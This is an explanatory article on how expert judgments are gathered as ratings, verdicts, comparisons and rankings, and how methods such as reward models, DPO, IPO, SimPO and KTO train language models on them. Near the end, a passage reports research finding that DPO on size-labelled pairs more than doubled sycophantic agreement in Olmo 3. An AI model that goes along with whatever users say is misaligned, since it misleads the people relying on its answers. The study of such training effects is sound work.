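# Single-response assessment and paired comparison: collecting expert judgments for training language models

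## The questions experts can be asked, and what their answers train

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Its first and longest training teaches it to predict the next word of existing documents, which is different from answering questions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train it again, and much of this second training relies on human judgments of the model's answers. The judges may be crowdworkers, or they may be experts in the field when an answer takes special knowledge to assess, as with medicines, tax law or program code.

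An expert shown one answer can decide whether it meets a written standard or rate it from 1 to 5. With two answers, she can choose the better one, and with three or more, she can rank them. The type of question affects how long the work takes and how much experts agree. It also determines which training methods can use the results, since some need two judged answers to the same prompt and others can learn from answers judged singly.

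### How judgments become training

The text a person sends to the model is the *prompt*, and an answer to it is a *response*. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, calculated one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on judgments shifts these probabilities towards the responses the judges favoured. Most methods also use a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and keep the policy close to it.

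The best-known method for training a model on human judgments has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked model responses to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for responses the contractors would prefer. Third, the policy (the model being trained) generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. The reward model replaces the human judges in this third step, so a limited number of human judgments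 can guide a very large amount of training.

The policy does not simply chase the score. For a response y to a prompt x, the reward it receives is

reward = score(x, y) − β · log( policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) )

where β is a number the developers choose. If the policy has come to give some response ten times the probability that the reference policy gives it, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the response loses 2.3β from its score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit, gave two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses near the kind the reward model saw in its own training.

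A second approach trains the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that made this approach popular, learns from a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also trains the policy directly, but it can learn from single responses marked good or bad.

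### The formats and their records

In an invented example, a person who takes a blood-pressure drug asks a language model whether ibuprofen is safe. The model produces four responses, A to D, and a pharmacist judges them. She passes a response only if it warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and work against the drug, and tells the person to consult a pharmacist or doctor before the first dose. Response A does both, asks which drug the person takes and suggests another painkiller to discuss. B does both in two bare sentences. C sends the person to a doctor but gives no warning. D assures the person that the combination is safe. A and B pass, C and D fail, and she ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst.

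| What the pharmacist decides | What the four responses leave in the file |
|---|---|
| Does this response meet the standard? | Four records: A pass, B pass, C fail, D fail |
| How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | Four records: A 5, B 4, C 2, D 1 |
| Which of these two responses is better? | Up to six records: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D |
| Which is better, and by how much? | The same six, each with a strength: A slightly over B, A much over D, and so on |
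| What is the order of all four? | One record: A, B, C, D |

The first two rows are *single-response assessments*, in which the pharmacist judges each response on its own and each record holds the prompt, one response and a verdict. A pass-or-fail verdict is only as clear as the standard behind it. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would later use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. The two-part standard for ibuprofen is similarly narrow. A training method that uses such verdicts, which are then called *unpaired labels*, doesn't need a second response to the same prompt.

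A *rating* replaces the verdict with a number. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) define a rating record as a prompt, a response and a whole number from 1 to 7. They ask assessors to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgment. A rating conveys more than a pass, but it requires more judgment from the assessor, who must decide what separates a 4 from a 5.

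For a *paired comparison*, the record needs the prompt, both responses and the choice. The form's designer must also decide how to record an assessor's lack of preference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people mark two items as equally good or as impossible to compare. They discarded the incomparable pairs and kept the ties, stored as half a vote for each side. Bansal and colleagues also offered "equal" as an answer, but discarded those records before training, saying that their reward model could not learn from them. This limit comes from their training formula, which needs a winner and a loser. Recording a tie as half a vote for each response can still train a model to bring the two scores together.

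A comparison can also ask how strongly the expert prefers one response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, shows a five-point form that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point form with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used the eight-point form, then reduced the answers to a winner and a loser for training. Both forms store the answer as a single whole number, as does a rating of one response. A "4" in a data file may therefore mean that one response is good or that response B beats response A, and a reader needs the rest of the record to tell which.

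A *ranking* stores the prompt and the ordered responses. It implies a comparison for every pair of responses, so the pharmacist's one ranking yields the six comparisons in the table. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt to save time, then split each ranking into pairs to train the reward model. The Plackett-Luce model can use the whole ranking at once.

Training software accepts much less than these forms can collect. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for the widely used open-source training library TRL, lists the fields of a paired record as "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". A single judgment has "prompt", "completion" (the response) and a "label" that is either true or false. The library's DPO trainer and reward-model trainer take the paired record, and its KTO trainer takes either. For the pharmacist, "A over C" becomes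 a record with A as chosen and C as rejected, and "D fail" becomes D with the label false. Neither record can hold a tie, a strength of preference or a rating of 4, so a team that wants those later has to keep the original judgments separately.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison has a winner and a loser, while a reward model must return a number. The usual bridge between them is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which takes its name from a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a score and that only the gap between two scores matters:

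P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Here z is A's score minus B's, and the result is the predicted probability that an assessor will choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores. Training computes the probability of each choice the assessors made and adjusts the scores to make those choices more probable. It does this by minimising −log sigmoid(score of winner − score of loser), averaged over all the comparisons.

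Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. But a chess player's rating rests on many games, whereas the pharmacist compares A with B once and nobody may ever look at either response again. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) raise this difficulty in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, noting that the formula was developed for repeated contests, while in language-model data only a few responses are ever compared with each other. The reward model has to make up for the missing comparisons by generalising from the wording of other responses.

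People's choices also violate the formula's assumptions. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of choosing the worse response shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two scores grows, but a tired assessor can click the wrong button however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Single scores also cannot represent circular preferences, in which an assessor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences over complex material can be circular.

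The formula uses only the gaps between scores, which matters more than the points above to anybody who needs to know whether a response is good enough. Suppose the reward model gives A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Adding 10 to each score leaves the gaps and predicted probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons fit both sets of scores equally well. The pharmacist's pass mark lies between B and C, which is between 0 and 1 on the first scale and between 10 and 11 on the second. Her six comparisons don't show this, because four dangerous responses or four excellent ones could have produced the same records. Lambert makes the same point about training data in general, that a chosen response can be better than the alternatives shown and still be wrong.

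The constant can even differ between prompts, because assessors only compare responses to the same prompt. The training formula alone therefore does not guarantee that a score of 2 on the ibuprofen question means the same as a score of 2 on a question about antibiotics.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed zero, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Developers still like to have one, so they set it themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' own responses. A positive score then means "better than the average human-written answer". That is useful to know, but zero is a pass mark only if the average human-written answer happens to be exactly at the standard.

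A reward model can also learn from ratings, which, unlike comparisons, determine the overall level of its scores. Bansal and colleagues rescaled their 1-to-7 ratings to between 0 and 1 and trained a model so that the sigmoid of its score was as close as possible to the rating. Adding 10 to every score would push nearly every prediction to the top of the scale, so the predictions would fit the ratings poorly.

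### Why the early work chose comparisons

The field settled on comparisons even though ratings record a level of quality and comparisons do not. The reasoning predates chatbots. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, argues that a rater often lacks "an absolute sense of how good an option is in isolation". A rating depends on what the system can do and on what else it might have done. To reward small improvements, a rater would have to give slightly better options slightly higher marks consistently over thousands of items, which gets harder as the distinctions get finer. The problem is worst early in training, when every output is poor.

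Christiano and colleagues then applied comparisons to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. With about 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The team said it used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

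That motive came from the researchers' experience with raters. In their experiment, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and tested whether a reward model learns better from the program's comparisons or from its exact scores. Comparisons worked clearly better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that exact scores were hard to fit. Neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The experiment therefore supports using comparisons as training data for some tasks, but it didn't test whether people compare more reliably than they rate.

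Stiennon and colleagues also chose comparisons when they worked with language. They released a public dataset of 64,832 comparisons of summaries and defended the choice in a footnote that refers to other recent work. Böhm and colleagues had already trained a summariser on people's ratings of about 2,500 news summaries, and it beat one trained on a standard automatic measure. The OpenAI teams still used ratings for evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues used seven-point scales to find out in what respects their summaries had improved, and Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall rating from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no judgments on each response they evaluated. According to Lambert, common practice is still to train on comparisons and keep ratings as additional information.

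### Crowdworkers and domain experts

The judges in these projects were not specialists. The contractors who compared robot clips received one or two sentences of instruction and spent three to five seconds on each pair. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Judging summaries was more demanding. Labelers in an earlier project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor, so Stiennon and colleagues used detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback to bring their labelers' judgments into line with their own. On a sample of comparisons, the labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, partly for their skill at spotting harmful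 responses.

This kind of quality control works when the research team can recognise a good answer itself and hires other people because it lacks the time to do all the work. A team that hires a pharmacist usually lacks her knowledge, so it cannot check her answers against its own judgment. The natural check is a second pharmacist, but if the two disagree, the cause may be an unsettled clinical question rather than carelessness. Her time also costs much more than the minimum wage, and reading four responses about drug interactions takes longer than watching a two-second clip.

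Unlike the early raters, she has professional training and written guidance that already give her a view of what one may safely tell a patient, even when she sees only one answer. The original case for comparisons was based on raters who had no such standard, so it should apply less strongly to her, at least for questions of safety and correctness. For tone or clarity, she is probably in much the same position as anyone else. This is an inference from how the two kinds of work differ; none of the three projects had experts and crowdworkers judge the same responses in both formats.

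## Training methods that need two responses to the same prompt

If the pharmacist judges only one response to each prompt, DPO cannot use her judgments, because its formula for a response's reward includes a term that takes far too much computation to calculate in practice. This term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

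### Why DPO needs a pair

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most reward after paying the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the known solution to this problem. For any reward, the best policy is

best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp( reward(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The exponential shifts probability towards responses with a high reward, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum, over every response the model could write to prompt x, of the response's reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β).

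Suppose the four ibuprofen responses are the only possible ones, their rewards are the scores used earlier, and β is 1. The reference probabilities are invented.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy | log(best policy / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 43% | 1.45 |
| B | 1 | 20% | 31% | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 30% | 17% | −0.55 |
| D | −1 | 40% | 9% | −1.55 |

Z(x) comes to 1.73, and its logarithm is 0.55. In every row, the last column is 0.55 less than the reward. The same relation holds for any β and any number of responses:

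reward(x, y) = β · log( policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term, the *log ratio* times β, is easy to compute from the probabilities that the two models assign to the response. Z(x) is much harder to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^50 different responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use on one response.

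The Bradley-Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two rewards. As Liu and colleagues point out, Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. In the table, A's log ratio minus B's is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards. If B had answered a different prompt, the subtraction would leave the difference between two unknown values of log Z. With a judgment of A alone, there is no second response to cancel Z(x), so KTO uses an estimated baseline in its place.

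The cancellation does not change which policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. However, the absolute level of the rewards is lost, as it is with a reward model trained on comparisons.

### The loss and a worked case

DPO puts the policy's own log ratios where a reward model's scores would go in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then minimises, averaged over all pairs,

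loss = −log sigmoid( β · log ratio of preferred response − β · log ratio of rejected response )

For example, β might be 0.1, and partway through training the preferred response might have a log ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1. The policy then gives the preferred response about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected response about 0.37 times. Multiplying the log ratios by β gives 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, so the policy in effect assigns a 57% chance to the assessor's actual preference, and the loss is about 0.55. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training because the policy was identical to the reference policy, which made the margin 0.

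Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with more weight the more the model favors the rejected response. At a margin of 0.3, the weight is 0.43. If the two log ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.3 and the weight 0.57. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning in their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

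In the standard DPO recipe, the reference policy generates both responses and people choose between them. If a team reuses pairs generated by other models, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between it and the models that produced the pairs. A team collecting expert judgments for DPO should therefore, if possible, show experts responses from the model it intends to train.

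### What a margin leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin as +2 and −1, and so the same loss of 0.55. But with −1 and −4, the preferred response has fallen to 37% of its original probability and the rejected one to 2%. Since probabilities add up to 1, the lost probability has gone to other responses, which nobody has judged. Log ratios of +5 and +2 also give a loss of 0.55, even though the rejected response is now seven times as probable as before.

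The probabilities of responses to the same prompt tend to rise and fall together during training because the responses share words and style. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model to imitate only the preferred responses in a public dataset, the probability of the rejected responses also rose. The same effect probably explains part of the fall in the probability of preferred responses under DPO, since lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers that of a preferred one that resembles it.

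A model can have a low DPO loss and still be more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. If the reference policy gave the rejected response a thousand times the probability of the preferred one, training can reach a low loss by narrowing that ratio without reversing it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) checked this on a trained model in *SimPO*, using the average log-probability per token so that long and short responses were comparable. The preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the pairs the model had been trained on.

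A pair can also consist of two bad answers. The pharmacist failed both C and D but still prefers C, and her comparison becomes a training record with C as the chosen response. Nothing in this record distinguishes it from the record for "A over B", where both responses pass.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe a hypothetical dataset whose preferred responses deserve about 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones deserve 6. A model that usually writes answers worth 9 may get worse if training makes the preferred responses more probable. They found this problem in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-judged responses, where about 80% of the preferred responses came from a weaker model than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the one they were training.

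Their remedy is to choose a loss according to whether the winners are better or worse than what the model already writes. Writing r for β times the log ratio, the two versions are

APO-zero loss = −sigmoid(r of preferred) + sigmoid(r of rejected)

APO-down loss = sigmoid(r of preferred) − sigmoid(r of preferred − r of rejected)

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss has a separate term for each response, and each term flattens once that response's probability has moved far, so a rejected response whose probability has already collapsed has little further effect on training. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more, which suits a model whose own responses are already better than the preferred ones.

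The team tested these losses by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the best gain, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Origin of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Imitating the winners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses by other, mostly weaker models; an AI judge chose | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 | −1.95 |
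| Two responses by the model itself; GPT-4-turbo chose | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 | 0.65 |
| The model's response against GPT-4-turbo's light revision of it | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 | 0.65 |
| The model's response against a fresh one by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | 2.45 |

In the first three rows, the better version of APO beat DPO and was the one predicted, APO-down for weak winning responses and APO-zero for strong ones. But these scores come from the best of 18 saved versions of each model, so they overstate how well every method typically did. Averaged over all 18, APO-down led in the second row and APO-zero gained almost nothing. The evidence also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and from AI judgments rather than human ones.

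GPT-4-turbo wrote the winning response in both of the last two rows. A light revision keeps most of the original wording, so the two responses differ mainly in what the reviser improved. Two independently written answers also differ in length, layout and tone, and the model can reduce the loss by learning any of these differences. Pairing a response with a pharmacist's correction of it would give the cleaner kind of pair.

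APO requires knowing how good the preferred response is relative to the model's usual output, which a comparison does not show. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues could infer this for a whole dataset from the models that wrote the responses, and they suggest using a reward model to choose the loss for each pair. A pass-or-fail verdict on the preferred response could also provide some of this information, since it would at least identify preferred responses that no training should make more probable.

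*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) addresses the problem by adding one term that directly raises the preferred response's probability and another that stops tokens in the rejected response from becoming extremely improbable. Afanasyev and Iov report better results than DPO on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. However, the first term raises the preferred response's probability even when that response is not worth imitating, so it would make C more probable in the pharmacist's pair, where both responses fail.

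### Reward models and other losses for pairs

A Bradley-Terry reward model needs pairs for much the same reason as DPO, since it too learns only from the difference between two scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that even infinite comparison data cannot determine the part of a score that depends only on the prompt. They add that good ratings of single responses could determine it, but are scarcer than comparisons. Unlike DPO, a reward model needs human pairs only for its own training, then scores responses one at a time.

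Some reinforcement learning algorithms still compare responses to the same prompt at this later stage. RLOO, for example, generates several responses to each prompt and credits each one with its score minus the average score of the others. This again removes any constant that the prompt adds to all of its responses' scores.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps DPO's log ratios but gives their difference a target:

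loss = ( log ratio of preferred − log ratio of rejected − 1 / (2τ) )²

The constant τ controls how far the policy may move. IPO's target addresses a weakness in DPO that appears when every pair has one clear verdict. If the pharmacist compares A with B once, the data record A winning 100% of the time, but no finite margin predicts a 100% win rate. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy stops restraining the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this to the missing reward model, whose training would have limited the scores. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target is 5. The worked case has a difference of 3 and a loss of 4, and a difference of 7 would give the same loss.

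*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, however, that IPO, like DPO, limits how far the ratio between the two responses' probabilities can move but not the probability of either one, so both can still fall. IPO's target for the change in this ratio can also be too small to change which response the model favours. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target must be larger than any lead the rejected response had under the reference policy.

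SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, drops the reference policy. A response's reward is β times its average log-probability per token, and the preferred response must lead by at least a set amount γ:

loss = −log sigmoid( reward of preferred − reward of rejected − γ )

This formula does not contain Z(x), so the algebra alone does not require pairs. The second response is useful because some prompts have far more predictable answers than others, so a high average may reflect an easy prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt largely removes that effect.

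ORPO adds two losses. One trains the model to imitate the preferred response, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The other compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the model's length-adjusted probability for the response. ORPO needs neither a reference policy nor a prior round of fine-tuning. Only the comparison requires a rejected response, so the first loss could also use an answer the pharmacist writes herself. ORPO always raises the probability of the preferred response, which makes it risky for pairs in which both answers fail.

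Meng and colleagues compared these losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's answers against its own, with a correction for length. SimPO won 21.5% of the time, DPO 15.1%, ORPO 14.7% and IPO 11.8%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gave each answer a mark out of 10, SimPO, DPO and ORPO all scored 7.3, so the ranking evidently depends on the test. More important for a team collecting judgments, all four losses use the same record of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, so the team can choose the loss after the experts have finished.

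### Learning the comparison itself

All the methods so far give each response a single number, from either a reward model or the policy. A *preference model* instead reads the prompt and both responses and predicts the probability that a person would choose the first response. It trains on the same comparisons, but it can represent circular preferences, which single scores cannot. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that the model becomes a Bradley-Terry reward model if it has to compute its prediction from one score minus another.

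When preferences are circular, there may be no best response for the policy to aim at. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead look for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. During training, the current policy writes one response to each prompt, and an opponent, such as a blend of the current policy and its starting point, writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the first response wins. The method therefore needs two responses per prompt both when people judge and during training.

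Munos and colleagues show that preferences can form a circle across a population even when each person's preferences are consistent. This can happen with three groups of equal size. The first prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, the third prefers 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Overall, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each two-thirds of the time. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the probability. A reward model gives them equal scores, but if one group is slightly smaller, the tie breaks and maximising the score produces the same response every time. Pharmacists with different priorities could form such a circle. Whether a team would then want varied responses depends on the question, since variation in style is harmless but variation in dosing advice can be harmful.

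### Comparing responses to different prompts

Joint preference optimization is an exception because it can use responses to different prompts. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed people two prompts, each with one response, and asked which response answered its own prompt better. In one case, a suggestion that a scratching dog might have dry skin beat a confused refusal to supply a chili recipe. Each had lost an earlier comparison with another response to its own prompt.

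The training loss looks like DPO's, but it uses the joint probability of the prompt and response, which is the prompt's probability times that of the response given the prompt. This can work because the policy covers whole prompt-and-response texts, so Z in the earlier algebra is a sum over all such texts. Z is therefore the same for every prompt and cancels out no matter which two items the assessor compares. However, training also makes the winning item's prompt more probable, which is of little use in a model that only has to answer. When the two prompts are identical, the loss reduces to DPO's.

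The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on comparisons labelled by ChatGPT, which also judged the results. Joint optimization beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. Joint optimization used both kinds of comparison, so it had about twice as many, but with equal amounts of data it still beat DPO by 4.2 points on summaries.

Comparing responses to different prompts may call for some caution, because two crowdworkers agreed on only 62% of comparisons between summaries of different posts, against 69% for summaries of the same post. When a response that had won its original comparison was compared with one that had lost on a different prompt, the earlier loser won 19% of the time and tied 28% of the time. A "rejected" response in a paired record was evidently worse than the response it was paired with, but it can be better than a chosen response elsewhere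 in the same file. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues also warn that some prompts are too different to compare, such as a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi.

*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) relaxes the rule in another way, by comparing a winning response to one prompt with a losing response to a different prompt during training. The assessors' task can stay the same.

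### Where developers still use DPO

At least one well-documented recent model still uses DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a DPO stage between imitation of good responses and reinforcement learning. The model no longer learned anything from imitating some completions, so the developers paired these with worse ones and trained it on the contrast, an approach called *delta learning*. Its premise is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

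People chose few, if any, of the winning responses in this stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so model size determined the label. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 are synthetic conversations of several turns. We can't tell from one open model how common this is among companies that keep their methods private. People have also helped produce pairs for some models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mention that Meta used human revisions of responses when it developed Llama 3.1 in 2024.

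Olmo 3's size-based pairs resemble those in the last row of the APO table, where DPO was harmful when the preferred responses came from a stronger model. One difference is that the rejected responses in the APO experiment came from the model being trained, so DPO made the model's own way of writing less likely, whereas other models wrote both responses in Olmo 3's pairs. Nobody has isolated this as the cause of the different results, but it fits the general point that a pair's effect depends on how both responses relate to the model being trained.

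Labeling pairs by model size costs nothing per pair, but training on those labels also reinforces any other traits that distinguish large models from small ones. Sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user says, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the size-based pairs.

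## Training methods that accept one judged response at a time

DPO cancels the hard-to-compute term Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Methods that learn from one judged response at a time need a substitute for the second response. It can be the model's own average response, a midpoint between typical good and bad responses, or a second network's estimate of Z(x).

### KTO and its reference point

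KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people make decisions under risk. People value an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles a loss typically weighed 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, carry this over to language models. The outcome is a response's log ratio, and the reference point z0 is the average log ratio of the responses the policy itself would write. The loss for one record is

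good response: λ_good · ( 1 − sigmoid( β · (log ratio − z0) ) )

bad response: λ_bad · ( 1 − sigmoid( β · (z0 − log ratio) ) )

where developers set the two weights λ, which are both 1 by default.

The average can replace a second response because Z(x) shifts the log ratio of every response to a prompt, and therefore their average, by the same amount. In the earlier example with four possible responses, the best policy's log ratios average 0.54 and its rewards average 1.08, weighting each response by how often the policy writes it. Response A has a log ratio of 1.45 and a reward of 2, so it is 0.9 above average on both measures.

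In practice z0 is a much rougher estimate. Writing new responses during training is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues reuse those already in the batch, the small set of records that the computer processes together. They match the first prompt with the second prompt's response, the second prompt with the third's, and so on, then average the log ratios and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the original pairings because people often chose those responses for being clearly good or bad, which makes their log ratios atypical. But all prompts in the batch share one z0, so Z(x) no longer cancels exactly. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for the method in the TRL library, advises processing at least four records at a time because the estimate is poor with fewer.

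Suppose the four mismatched log ratios are 0.9, 0.2, −0.3 and 1.2, which gives a z0 of 0.5, and β is 0.1. The pharmacist passed A, whose log ratio is now +2. The sigmoid of 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) is 0.54, so A's loss has fallen from 0.50 at the start of training to 0.46. She failed D, but its log ratio has also risen, to +1, perhaps because it shares wording with A. The sigmoid of 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) is 0.49, so D's loss has risen from 0.50 to 0.51. The next training step raises A's probability and lowers D's. Raising every response's log ratio equally would not reduce A's loss, because z0 would rise by the same amount.

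The sigmoid flattens in both directions, so a record has the most influence when its log ratio is near z0. With β at 0.1, a passed response whose log ratio is 40 below z0 has only about 7% of that influence. DPO, by contrast, gives nearly full weight to a pair whose margin is equally far in the wrong direction. Under KTO, labels that conflict strongly with the rest of the training therefore have little effect, which helps if those labels are mistakes. But if the pharmacist is right and the model has learned a bad habit from the other labels, her correction also has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

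The separate weights let a team use unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good labels (λ_good times their number) be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad labels, while Hugging Face lowers the upper limit to 4/3. If pharmacists pass 900 responses and fail 300, the first range gives each failure 2 to 3 times the weight of a pass. That range comes from benchmarks that reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the bad labels the larger total weight, and advising on drug interactions seems to be such a task.

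### How KTO compares with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 billion parameters on public preference data, treating each preferred response as good and each rejected one as bad. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those in the dataset. After a first round of fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that round, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

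The largest gaps appeared when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BBH (varied hard reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both responses to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response to each prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
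| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a DPO-style loss curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |

On tests of general knowledge and programming, KTO and DPO were less than one point apart. The last two rows suggest that KTO's advantage on mathematics and reasoning came mostly from the flattening sigmoid. Removing z0, the substitute for the second response, lowered scores by about 4 points, while replacing the sigmoid with a curve like DPO's lowered them by 9 to 11.

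To test unbalanced labels, the team discarded 90% of the good responses and kept all the bad ones. They raised the weight on the remaining good labels to 13.3, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still beat its DPO counterpart. On conversations from the OpenAssistant project, KTO also beat DPO with one response per prompt and 72% less data. In these experiments, though, a "bad" response was one that had lost a comparison. Nobody had judged the responses individually, and some of these bad responses must have been acceptable answers.

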